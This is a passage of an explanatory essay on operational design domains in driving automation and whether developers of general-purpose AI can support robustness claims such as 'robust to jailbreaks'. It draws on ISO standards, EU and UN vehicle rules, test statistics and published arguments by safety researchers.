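# Operational Design Domains and Robustness Claims for General-Purpose AI

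## Robustness claims and operational design domains

An operational design domain, or ODD, is the declared set of conditions under which a system is designed to work. The term comes from driving automation, where the conditions include road type, weather, speed and traffic. A carmaker that declares an ODD makes a safety claim only for those conditions. Developers release general-purpose AI, such as the large language models behind chatbots, without declaring an ODD. General-purpose AI means a model, or a system that contains one, that can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and was not designed for a single use. Safety engineers and AI researchers disagree about how much anyone can claim for such a system without a declared domain.

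A regulator might approve a driving system for motorways in dry weather, and a company might call its chatbot "robust to jailbreaks", meaning that users cannot trick it past its safeguards. Both sound like assurances, which raises the question of what would have to go wrong for each to be false.

For the driving system, it is fairly easy to tell whether the assurance has failed. It has failed if the car drifts out of its lane on a dry motorway and hits the barrier. If someone manages to use the system on a snowy mountain lane and it crashes there, the assurance about dry motorways survives, but the claim also has to address why the system could be switched on there. Guidance from the University of York on autonomous vehicles calls for evidence that the vehicle operates safely within the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing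 control to a human driver or by minimising risk in some other way. The assurance would therefore also fail if rain began to fall and the car carried on as before. Engineers call the moment when conditions stop matching the declared ones a domain exit, and what the system does next its fallback.

Suppose a user gets the chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent. The company might reply that the user spent three weeks on it, that they reached the model through a channel without the usual filters, or that this happens once in a million conversations. Any of these replies could be reasonable, but nobody can check them against the original claim that the chatbot is "robust to jailbreaks", because it didn't specify effort, channels or rates. The claim can be read so strictly that one success by anybody refutes it, or so loosely that nothing does.

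### Terms

Robustness is the degree to which a system keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs vary, whether by chance or by an attacker's design. Chance variation alone often causes problems. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) describes a model that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading a diabetic eye disease during training, but then could not grade many of the images that clinics in Thailand had taken in poor light.

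In adversarial settings, an attacker chooses how the inputs vary. An adversarial example is an input modified to make a machine learning model misclassify it or otherwise misbehave. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that led vision systems to mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce output its safeguards are meant to prevent. In the taxonomy, a jailbreak comes from the system's own user, unlike instructions that a third party hides in a web page or document for the model to read. A universal jailbreak works across many forbidden requests, so an attacker can reuse it.

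A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The practice is much older than modern AI. Habli, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases*, trace it to the British nuclear industry, which adopted safety cases in 1965 after the Windscale fire of 1957. They quote the UK Defence Standard 00-56, which ties the argument to "a specific application in a specific operating environment". General-purpose AI fits this badly, because developers create such models, in Habli and colleagues' words, "without an explicit consideration of the final system". Recent safety cases for the most capable models therefore tend to argue about what the model could do in the wrong hands, apart from any one deployment. (A deployment is one particular use of a model, with its own users, tools, instructions and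 surroundings.)

Engineers have a standard way to describe a car's operating environment, called the operational design domain (ODD). SAE J3016, from the engineering body SAE International, defines the ODD as the conditions in which a "driving automation system or feature thereof is specifically designed to function". The British standards body BSI's glossary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces this definition and notes that the conditions can include environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. ASAM, a standards association in the car industry, gives two examples. A low-speed shuttle's ODD might be a set of fixed urban routes with pedestrians and cyclists, while a motorway system's ODD might be a four-lane divided motorway in dry conditions only.

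ISO's specification for describing ODDs (ISO, 2023) is mainly for automation levels 3 and 4, at which a car drives itself under some conditions. A level 5 car would drive itself everywhere, so its ODD is unlimited. If a company gives an assurance about a chatbot without stating any conditions, its claim is similarly unlimited, whether or not the company meant it to be.

### The five parts of a bounded claim

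A bounded claim states a property, the domain where it holds, the disturbances or attackers the claim covers, a limit on failures, and the confidence in that limit.

Much of this follows from the definition of robustness that Freiesleben and Grote give. In their account it makes little sense to call a thing robust and stop there. One has to name what stays stable (the target), what changes (the modifier), how far the modifier may change (the domain of robustness) and how much movement in the target is tolerable. Write T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the range of changes and α for the tolerance. Then T is robust to M if

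d(T, T | do(M = m)) ≤ α for every m in D

where do(M = m) means that someone sets the modifier to the value m, and d measures how far the target has moved as a result. For the eye-disease model, T might be its accuracy, M the lighting in the clinic, D the lighting that clinics actually have, and α a loss of two percentage points.

The range D matters in this definition because a target that no change in the modifier could affect would be robust only trivially, since the modifier would not be a cause of the target. Real systems fail under some changes, so it is useful to know which ones they withstand. The tolerance depends on what is at stake. Freiesleben and Grote would allow a much larger tolerance for a filter for emails from fraudulent academic publishers than for a model that supports clinical decisions.

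A bounded claim differs from their definition in two ways. It divides the range of changes into the conditions in which the system operates and the disturbances that may occur there. It also includes a level of confidence, because the definition concerns how a system actually behaves, whereas a claim rests on a finite number of tests. When an attacker causes the disturbance, the claim needs a threat model that specifies who the attacker is, what they can change and how much effort they can put in. Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks similarly, by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

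The table sets a full claim for the motorway system, with illustrative figures, beside the statement about the chatbot.

| Part of the claim | Motorway driving system | Chatbot "robust to jailbreaks" |
|---|---|---|
| Property | Causes no collision, and hands over or stops safely at a domain exit | Produces no forbidden output, but with no list of what is forbidden |
| Domain | Four-lane divided motorway, dry, up to 110 km/h | Blank |
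| Disturbances or attackers | Sudden braking ahead, vehicles cutting in, debris, low sun; no deliberate interference | Jailbreaks, with no word on who attempts them, with what access or for how long |
| Limit on failures | One per million hours of driving | Blank |
| Confidence | 95% | Blank |

The motorway claim plainly does not cover a prankster who paints false lane markings. A regulator can see that gap and object to it, whereas a critic of the chatbot claim would first have to guess what the company meant.

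A developer cannot fill the blanks later by measuring the chatbot's failure rate. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) explains that a harm rate depends on the model and on how testers try to draw out harmful answers, how they score them, what threat model they use and how they sample. A stricter judge that flags borderline answers, for instance, will find a higher rate for the same model. Two companies could each report that 2% of attacks succeed and yet provide quite different levels of protection.

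A claim can be false even if the form is complete. Habli and colleagues warn that safety cases can decay into paperwork. The review of the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft in Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. The last two rows of the table in particular need supporting evidence.

### What a clean test record supports

A system that never fails in n tests may still have a true failure rate well above zero. Eypasch and colleagues (1995) made this point in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. They recommended the rule of three, which they took from the statistician James Hanley. Under this rule, if an event has not occurred in n independent cases, one can be 95% confident that its probability is at most about 3/n.

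The reasoning takes a few lines. If each trial fails with probability p, then each trial passes with probability 1 − p, and n independent trials all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is nearly −3. The approximation is decent even for n = 20, giving 15% where the exact answer is 14%.

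Eypasch and colleagues applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder operations that reported no major blood vessel injuries leading to death or the loss of a limb. The upper limit on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Even when a small series reports none, the true rate could therefore be higher than surgeons would accept.

The rule also gives the number of failure-free trials that a claim requires. A limit of 0.1% needs about three thousand (exactly 2,995, as *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) calculates), and a limit of one in a million needs about three million. If an hour of driving counts as one trial, the motorway claim in the table requires three million hours without a failure, which is a thousand cars driving day and night for 125 days. A single failure would raise the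 requirement to about 4.7 million hours. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in 1993 that demonstrating very small failure probabilities by testing takes a very large number of trials, and *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a study of AI agents, cites them for this.

Tests of chatbots are usually much smaller. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, so a model that refuses all of them has an upper limit of roughly 0.57% on its failure rate. Such a result is useful evidence about common failures, since Kaur calculates that 299 clean prompts are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1% at the 95% standard, but it is weak evidence about rare ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would refuse all 520 about 59% of the time, and one that fails once in 2,000 would do so about 77% of the time, so a clean result barely helps to tell the two models apart.

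All of this assumes that the trials are independent. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* gives the example of testers who count several pages of one bank statement, or many invoices on one supplier's template, as separate trials and so understate their uncertainty. The equivalent mistake with a chatbot would be to count 3,000 rewordings of one request as 3,000 trials. They are equivalent to somewhere between one and 3,000 independent trials, and it is hard to know how many.

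The result also holds only for the conditions that the testers sampled. Three thousand drives without a failure on dry motorways give no limit on the failure rate for wet ones. Even inside the domain, the limit applies only to the mixture of conditions sampled. If 30 of the 3,000 drives took place in low sun, the overall limit is 0.1%, but the limit for low sun alone is 3/30, or about 10%. A car that failed on one in twenty drives into low sun, and never otherwise, would still produce the same perfect record about one time in five. Testers can use a declared domain to decide which conditions to sample and to see which they have sampled too little, so it matters for the arithmetic as well as for the wording of a claim. If the evidence does not cover the whole domain, the York guidance suggests restricting the domain further.

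Attackers do not choose prompts at random. An attacker may search for a prompt that would turn up once in ten million ordinary conversations, then use it every time. The rule of three does not bound this risk. Tests by skilled attackers can be more informative than random prompts. Kaur considers an attack campaign that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. A single failed campaign provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark looking for a one-in-1,000 failure. This calculation requires knowing both percentages, and Kaur's are hypothetical.

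People disagree about what robustness claims a developer may make for general-purpose AI. One view, close to the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf's proposal to apply operational design domains to AI, is that a system with no declared domain can carry no robustness claim. Another is that each deployment needs its own claim, and that whoever puts the model to a particular use should state the domain. Others think a developer can limit the claim to a particular harm and a stated amount of attacker effort. Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can describe the operating conditions of a language model, whether developers can keep a model within them, and whether doing so limits an attacker.

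## How a declared domain limits what a carmaker claims

To arrive at a claim like the one about dry motorways, a carmaker's engineers list the conditions that affect the car, decide which values of each to permit, work out what could go wrong within those values, and test for it. On the road, the car has to compare its surroundings with the declared values, detect a domain exit, and carry out its fallback. The claim depends on all of these steps, including those the car performs after it is sold.

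### Listing the conditions

ISO 34503, published in 2023, supplies a vocabulary for the first step. It sorts conditions into three groups. Scenery elements are things with a fixed place, such as zones, roads, junctions and bridges. Environmental conditions cover weather, airborne particles, light and the car's data connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the car itself. Traffic lights and drawbridges count as scenery because they stay in place, even though their state changes.

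Each group contains more specific attributes. A road has a type, a geometry, lanes, signs, edges and a surface, and its lane markings may be clear, blurred, absent or temporary. Rain has a rate, measured in millimetres per hour. Developers may add their own attributes if they justify them, put them in the right place in the hierarchy and provide an objective way to measure them.

When a developer lists a broad attribute in an ODD, the ODD covers everything that attribute includes. If it lists rain without qualification, it includes heavy rain, so a car that can handle only light rain (less than 2.5 mm an hour, in ISO's example) needs an ODD that states that limit. Likewise, a declared zone includes everything inside it unless the developer explicitly excludes it. Vague wording therefore commits a carmaker to more, whereas the vagueness of a claim like "robust to jailbreaks" protects the company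 that makes the chatbot.

Permitted values can depend on one another. In another of ISO's examples, a car may drive at up to 70 km/h when it is dry but only 40 km/h in rain. The domain can also limit how long a condition lasts, for example by allowing up to two minutes of heavy rain.

Engineers also distinguish the ODD from the target operational domain, which is the conditions where someone wants to use the car, and the current operational domain, which is the conditions around the car at a given moment. A city council that wants a shuttle can describe its streets as a target domain and compare manufacturers' ODDs with it. ISO concedes that in practice no ODD will cover everything that can occur in the target domain, so it requires an objective boundary and a fallback.

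Here is a small ODD for the motorway system, with illustrative values.

| Attribute | Permitted values | How the car checks |
|---|---|---|
| Zone | Mapped motorways in one country | Satellite positioning, map |
| Road type | Divided, two lanes each way; no slip roads or toll plazas | Map |
| Lane markings | Clear; none blurred, missing or temporary | Cameras |
| Temporary structures | None, so no cones, roadworks or closures | Cameras, live traffic data |
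| Rain and surface | No rain, dry surface | Rain sensor, cameras |
| Visibility | At least 200 m | Cameras, laser scanner |
| Light | Daylight, including low sun | Light sensor |
| Other road users | Cars, lorries, buses, motorcycles | Cameras, radar |
| The car itself | Up to 110 km/h, no trailer | Speed and towbar sensors |

This list has no entry for wind, so whether a gale on a viaduct falls inside the domain depends on how its author treats unlisted conditions. A careful ODD would specify that too. The list omits pedestrians because the law bans them from motorways, but a driver may still get out of a broken-down car. This is a rare event inside the domain, and the carmaker has to plan for it.

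### From the domain to requirements and tests

A car can cause a crash even when nothing in it is broken. ISO 21448, a 2022 standard on the "safety of the intended functionality", covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but its designers overlooked a situation or its sensors cannot cope with one. Engineers look for triggering conditions, which are features of a scene that set off such a failure, such as low sun behind a white lorry. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) uses a similar concept, operational safety, which covers hazards from missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight, and from foreseeable misuse.

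When engineers find a triggering condition that creates too much risk, they can improve the system or take the condition out of the ODD. The domain is therefore partly a result of the safety work. ISO expects the domain to grow or shrink during development.

ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles, covers hazards from components trained on data. Nobody can write a complete rule for what road debris looks like, so engineers specify how well a trained detector must perform over a range of inputs, and they take that range from the ODD.

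For the motorway system, the reasoning might go as follows. If the car travels at speed v, takes t seconds to react and then brakes at a deceleration a, it stops within

d = vt + v²/2a

A car travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) needs about 108 metres to stop, assuming a one-second reaction time and a deceleration of 6 m/s² on a dry surface. If the car is to stop in its lane, the detector must recognise debris at least 108 metres away in every kind of light that the ODD permits, including low sun. The developers therefore need training and test images of debris in low sun at that distance.

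Suppose the carmaker wants to add rain to the domain. If the deceleration falls to 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises to about 147 metres, and rain also makes it harder for the cameras to see that far. The carmaker could demand a better detector or cap the speed in rain at about 93 km/h, which brings the distance back to 108 metres. Even with the cap, it would have to show that the detector reaches 108 metres in the rain. Adding one condition to the domain therefore creates a new requirement and a new set of tests.

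This works best when perception is a separate component. Some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from camera image to steering. In October 2026 Japan's delegation to the UN working group on automated driving proposed discussing whether such systems need their own rules, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation. The delegation was concerned that outsiders can see little of how the model reaches a decision, that its behaviour is hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. A carmaker can still declare an ODD for a system like this, but there is no separate detector to test against the 108-metre requirement, so more of the evidence has to come from tests of the whole car.

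Engineers then turn the ODD into test scenarios. If the domain includes dry motorways in low sun, a scenario might have a lorry cut in front of the car at a given moment in those conditions. The European Commission distinguishes nominal scenarios, which cover ordinary traffic, from critical scenarios, which include very improbable events, and failure scenarios, in which the car's own components fail. ISO requires testers to compare their scenarios with the ODD to see how much of it the scenarios cover.

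Some tests should take place at and beyond the domain's boundary. For example, a motorway system should not engage if someone tries to switch it on in a snowy lane. These tests support the part of the carmaker's claim about leaving the domain, which driving on dry motorways cannot establish.

### Noticing an exit and reaching safety

While it drives, the car compares the current operational domain with the declared one. ISO requires developers to define ODD attributes so that the car can detect whether it is still inside its ODD, and expects the car to predict when it is approaching the boundary, early enough to respond. It can then prompt a human to take over, switch to a mode with lower performance, or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, which the European Commission defines as one that minimises risk in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition.

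The time a driver has to take over depends on how far ahead the car can detect the boundary of its domain. Suppose a person reading a book needs ten seconds to take over. At 110 km/h, the car covers 306 metres in that time. If its cameras first recognise traffic cones at 150 metres, the driver gets about five seconds. So the car needs earlier warning, perhaps from live traffic data, or a fallback that works without the driver. If the car stops by itself, it may do so in a live lane, where another driver can run into it.

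A car can also wrongly detect that it has left its domain. Under the EU's rules for automated parking, added by the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), a car that appears to have left because of a positioning error may continue its trip without a safety stop once it confirms that it is inside. Recognised misuse or damage, by contrast, requires the car to go directly to a stopped, safe state. Carmakers have to strike a balance, because a monitor that reacts to every brief change in the data will stop cars needlessly, while one that waits for confirmation will sometimes stop them late.

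### What the law requires and who checks it

In the EU, the manufacturer writes the ODD, and an approval authority or its technical service assesses the system before the vehicle can go on sale. Under the European Commission's 2022 regulation, the manufacturer's application has to describe the ODD, explain how the design handles conditions beyond it, and state that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable if it is higher than that of a human-driven vehicle providing a similar service in similar situations inside the ODD. A shuttle approved for a quiet campus therefore has to be at least as safe as human-driven vehicles there, and its approval is not evidence that it would be safe in a city centre.

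The law also sets outer limits. The 2022 regulation covers vehicles in a predefined area, vehicles on a predefined route between two hubs, and automated valet parking, where a car parks itself. Member states keep the right to regulate where such vehicles may circulate. In their 2026 paper *Type Approval for ADS*, Lujan Tutusaus, Hidalgo and Flix look for mismatches among the rules on automated driving and propose an approach in which the ODD is central.

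The March 2026 amendment, now part of the consolidated regulation, shows how a narrow domain can support a strong claim. A car that parks itself must avoid every collision with a road user or obstacle that crosses or blocks its path in the direction of travel. The European Commission can demand this because the car operates in a parking area at no more than 30 km/h. Under the earlier assumptions about reaction and braking, it stops from that speed within about 14 metres. The manufacturer chooses the exact speed limit to suit the parking area and specifies the smallest person or other vulnerable road user that the car can detect, while the authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can order additional tests within the ODD.

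Rules with a wider scope are on the way. On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted two parallel instruments, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. According to *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026), both require a safety level at least equal to that of a "competent and careful human driver". Manufacturers must submit a safety case with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads across the ODD. They must also run an audited safety management system and keep reporting events after the sale, including operation outside the ODD.

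The ODD description resembles ISO's list. The law firm Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, on the January 2026 draft of the global regulation, mentions geographic limits, road type and condition, speed limits, weather, lighting and other road users. The draft's requirements were general, for instance that the system's driving "shall not cause a collision", and none were numerical. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) records a co-chair of the drafting group explaining at a UN meeting in March 2026 that the texts rely more on management systems, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass or fail tests. The number in a bounded claim, such as one collision per million hours, would therefore have to come from the manufacturer's own safety case.

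The two instruments differ mainly in who checks the vehicles. Regulation No. 185 is for places such as the EU and Japan, where an authority approves a vehicle before sale and other participating countries recognise the approval. A car may therefore be driven in one country after an authority in another examined its ODD. The global regulation also covers countries such as Canada and the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the global regulation is not binding until a country puts it into national law, and a country that decides it cannot do so has to explain why. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

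Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the participating countries on 30 July, and it counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of them object, so the earliest adoption date is the end of January 2027. Countries are also still working on a guidance document for both instruments. One proposed edit, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, replaces "violation" with "failure to meet the ODD conditions" and "the ADS", meaning the whole automated driving system, with "an ADS feature". The second change matters because one car may have a motorway feature and a parking feature with different domains, and evidence for one would not support claims about the other.

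Sandhu and colleagues note that the UN rules assume the software will not learn while it drives. If a car changed its own behaviour on the road, the carmaker's test results would gradually stop applying to it, even if the domain stayed the same.

### What a figure from inside a domain means

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in US cities, has published one of the largest sets of results for driverless cars. It analyzed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune (November 2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. This is strong evidence that the cars are safer overall than human drivers in the places and conditions where they drove.

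It is weaker evidence about any one part of the domain, for the same reason that 3,000 clean drives reveal little about the 30 that took place in low sun. Suppose, purely for illustration, that human drivers covering the same miles would have had 5% of their injury crashes on freeways. An overall reduction of 82% is then compatible with a car that has no advantage at all on freeways, if it has about 86% fewer injury crashes everywhere else:

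0.95 × 0.137 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.18

A car with twice the human crash rate on freeways could still produce the same overall figure if it had about 92% fewer injury crashes elsewhere. A passenger who wants to know how safe the car is on freeways needs a separate figure based on enough freeway miles. The same is true for a new city or for snow.

If a company's cars stay off the road in snow, a fair comparison with human drivers has to leave out human crashes in snow. The human drivers also need to have been on similar streets at similar times of day, since a national average would include rural roads that a city taxi never uses. An analyst can use the ODD to decide which human crashes to count.

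### Construction closures and other weak edges

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways. Fortune reported that several had driven into a construction closure and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo said that no collisions or injuries resulted. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued service on city streets.

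Since nobody was hurt, a count of injury crashes would not include these events. A company could publish an excellent crash figure while its cars repeatedly entered places they should have avoided. This is a good reason to report operation outside the ODD separately, as the UN rules require, even when nobody is injured.

A declared domain also makes a narrow response like California's easier. The state withdrew permission for one type of road and left the rest in place. If a company had claimed only that its cars were safe, without specifying roads, the regulator would have had less information for deciding which part of the claim to suspend.

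What failed depends on whether the domain included construction closures. If it did, the cars drove badly within their declared conditions. If it did not, they failed to detect that they had left the domain and did not carry out a fallback. A bounded claim that covers both driving inside the domain and leaving it is false in either case, but the engineers would look for the fault in different places.

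Roadworks are a difficult case because they are temporary. They are fairly easy to describe, since ISO's vocabulary already includes temporary road structures, mobile work zones, and temporary signs and lane markings, but it is harder to know where they are at a given time. A map that is accurate in the afternoon can be wrong by midnight, and a road crew that announces a closure in advance may still put the cones somewhere else. These errors can occur without anyone trying to mislead the car, unlike when someone deliberately alters a road sign.

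For car parks, the EU's parking rules require the operating manual to include a process for assessing planned changes to the domain. This is easier because the site is small and the manual must assign responsibility for its safe operation. A freeway network is much larger, and many contractors and emergency services change it at short notice. NHTSA's plans for updated guidance on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs lists among the papers of an October 2026 meeting, include a possible chapter on work zones. The proposed topics are open for comment until the end of July 2027.

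A more basic cause of late detection can be that the car often judges the conditions with the same sensors that the conditions impair. Fog thick enough to hide a stationary lorry may also make it harder to measure how far the cameras can see. The monitor is then more likely to fail in the conditions where the car needs it. A carmaker that multiplies the probability that the monitor fails by the probability that the car misses an obstacle, as if the two were independent, will underestimate the risk of both happening together. A separate source of information, such as a weather service or a vehicle ahead, helps to the extent that it does not share the weakness.

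ISO also lets manufacturers set their own ODD boundaries, which is a problem because a company could exclude every condition in which its car has performed badly. Its claim would then be hard to refute but would cover very little. In the extreme case, the company could define the ODD as "wherever the car does not crash", and no evidence could refute the claim. The requirements for objective boundaries and for attributes that the car can monitor rule out that definition, because a driver or regulator must be able to tell in advance whether a given road is inside the domain. Manufacturers can still choose a small domain, which is acceptable if customers know how small it is.

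A very tight domain has a drawback, though, because the car leaves it more often. Suppose the motorway system leaves its domain once every 100 hours, and one in 10,000 of these exits ends in a collision during the handover or the stop. Exits alone would then cause one collision per million hours, the whole limit in the illustrative claim, even if the car made no mistakes on a dry motorway. Excluding light rain might make driving inside the domain safer but the car as a whole more dangerous, depending on how well it handles the exits. A carmaker needs to count exits as well as crashes to know whether the exclusion makes the car safer overall.

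The UN rules do not yet fully settle what a car should record after it leaves its declared domain. *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, explains that the rules distinguish features that need a fallback user, a person ready to take over, from features that do not. If nobody takes over when asked, the car has to bring itself to a controlled state that the rules call a mitigated risk condition. In September 2026, the United Kingdom submitted a paper on open questions about that condition, including how to assess the risk, when a feature should switch off after the car leaves its domain and what obligations follow a stop. The paper, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, offers three possible solutions for what a car with no fallback user should record after leaving its domain.

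## The view that a system with no declared domain can carry no robustness claim

The motorway system has to recognise debris 108 metres away because its ODD permits 110 km/h on a dry surface. Without those two conditions, testers could not have worked out the distance or known which images to collect. On one view, developers of general-purpose AI cannot support any claim that their models are robust, because they declare no such conditions.

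### Khlaaf's operating envelope

Heidy Khlaaf proposed ODDs for AI in general in March 2023. Khlaaf's *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* separates a system's task from the harm it may cause while performing it. For example, an automated car might have to get into the correct lane before a turn. Khlaaf's matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 m/s². A car that always reached the correct lane could still break this rule. Engineers can write such a rule only because the domain specifies that other road users will be present and which speeds are legal.

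Khlaaf complains that AI developers tend to treat a model that does what they intended as safe, while auditors measure general properties of models without considering where the models will operate. For models that handle many kinds of input and task, the lack of an ODD has made evaluating risk "intractable due to the sheer number of applications and therefore, risks posed". Developers also cannot tell when such a model will stop behaving as they intended.

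Khlaaf compares this with type certification in aviation. An authority such as the US Federal Aviation Administration approves a particular design against specific airworthiness requirements, and there is no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. Khlaaf therefore thinks evaluators should assess a model separately for each intended use, and offers five categories for describing a use. Khlaaf considers it unproductive to suppose that they must first learn to assess the model for every conceivable task.

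| Category | What it covers | Some of Khlaaf's entries |
|---|---|---|
| Application | The field of use | Human health, law, journalism, security and defence |
| Users and agents | People who build, run, use or feel the effects of the system | End user, data subject, data labeller, human in the loop |
| Vector | The part of the system through which a hazard arises | Training data, source code, user interface, monitoring |
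| Protected characteristics | Grounds on which harm may fall unequally | Race, disability, age, language |
| Assets | Things the organisation has to protect | Data, computing power, staff, money |

An assessor chooses an application and a level of detail, such as the system's design or its source code, then works through the other categories and looks for hazards that arise from combinations of them. Khlaaf's sample lists are only a starting point, but taking one entry from each category gives 17 × 16 × 17 × 19 × 7 combinations, or about 615,000. Fixing the application reduces this to about 36,000, most of which an assessor could dismiss quickly.

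One of Khlaaf's worked examples is a program that classifies images of skin as cancerous or not. The hazard is that the training images under-represent some groups, and the trigger is use of the program on non-white skin. Under the five categories, the assessor enters human health, end user, training data, race and data. The potential effect is that the program misses a cancer or labels it benign.

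The assessor then scores the risk by combining a severity, from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor), with a frequency, from A (frequent) to E (improbable). Khlaaf scores this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. Another assessor might choose 1, since a missed skin cancer can kill and Khlaaf's catastrophic category includes death. Next, the assessor lists measures that would reduce the risk, such as adding images of darker skin. The assessor turns these into safety requirements, scores the hazard again, and repeats the process until no undesirable risk remains. In the worked example, Khlaaf leaves the columns for the measures and the new score blank.

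Khlaaf's other examples are a calculation error that makes a self-driving car accelerate out of control and the distress of a data labeller who has to read hateful material about their own gender identity. The labeller's distress occurs before anyone deploys the model, so no test of the finished model would reveal it.

### Hazards need a function and an environment

In *Assurance of AI Systems*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why the missing domain matters. They use "assurance" to mean a justified belief that harmful failures will be rare, for instance no more than one in a million demands. To justify such a belief, engineers have to identify the hazards, which they can anticipate from what a system does and where it operates. For a general-purpose model, they would have to consider every function anyone might ask of it and every environment in which anyone might deploy it.

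Giving a system a specific function can also remove hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby's example is a medical advice system, which has no need to ask its language model how to make chemical weapons and should be unable to. The builders can block such requests without making the advice worse. The developer of the underlying model is less free to block them, because another customer may have a legitimate reason to ask about toxic chemicals.

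Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, divide traditional safety engineering into eight steps. Engineers describe the environment, state what the system should do, look for hazards where the two interact, write safety requirements, and check that these deal with all the hazards. Then they specify the design, verify that the finished system satisfies the requirements, and assemble an assurance case, which is a safety case extended to other properties such as security. The developer of a general-purpose model has trouble with the first five steps because the application is unknown. Specifying the design and verifying the system are also difficult, because nobody understands in detail how a trained model works.

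In aviation, the failures have come from the steps that depend on the application. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to verify that the software met its requirements. The accidents came from requirements that did not address the hazards. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the engineers had not addressed the possible failure of a single sensor. If AI followed the same pattern, a developer who tested a model extensively without declaring a domain would be neglecting the most dangerous part of the work. AI may not follow the pattern exactly, since verification is much weaker for trained models than for flight software.

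Bloomfield and Rushby conclude that "it is impossible to provide assurance without knowing the application context" and the potential hazards. They kept this conclusion when they revised their report in June 2025, after models that reason step by step had become common. They wrote that more capable models changed the scale and urgency of the risk but not their assessment.

They also make the aviation analogy more precise. The FAA certifies aircraft, engines and propellers, and it examines software only as part of a specific function in a specific aircraft. An engine maker can sell the same type for several aircraft, so an authority can certify a component before anyone knows its final use. This counts less against Khlaaf than it first appears to, because the engine still has an envelope, though a general one. Its certificate sets operating limits, such as maximum temperatures and shaft speeds,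 and the aircraft's designers have to stay within them.

### Systems without a defined scope

Gebru and Torres (2024), in *First Monday*, criticise the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an imagined system with more intelligence than anything known. They argue that engineers can use standard methods to evaluate a system with a specific application, but that "undefined systems like 'AGI' cannot be appropriately tested for safety". Much of the article traces the goal of AGI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, but the argument about testing does not depend on that history.

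Gebru and Torres urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which they can develop safety protocols. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarizing their article, describes this as a call for "well-defined and well-scoped systems". The 2025 position paper *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* similarly asks researchers to be more specific about their engineering goals.

Gebru and Torres's argument applies less directly to a language model that already exists. Nobody can test a system that has not been specified or built, but testers can run a released model as often as they like, even though its use remains undefined. The argument therefore applies to a released model only if testers need to know how it will be used, as Khlaaf maintains and as Bloomfield and Rushby also do.

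More recent work applies the same idea to military AI. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), which Khlaaf co-wrote, argues that judging whether an AI model is fit for a military purpose requires considering how unreliable it may be in changing and uncertain environments, especially in situations it has not encountered before. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) borrows from driving ODDs and suggests that testers first specify "a bounded mission and behavioral envelope". Confidence in the system would then apply to one role, such as advising or planning, under stated assumptions.

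### The argument and its premises

Together these authors supply the material for an argument that none of them states in quite this form:

1. A robustness claim covers some range of conditions.
2. Which behaviour is acceptable in those conditions, and what harm can follow, depends on the system's function and surroundings.
3. A general-purpose model with no declared domain may have almost any function in almost any surroundings.
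4. Nobody can find and assess the hazards of every function in every setting.
5. So nobody can support a robustness claim about such a model.

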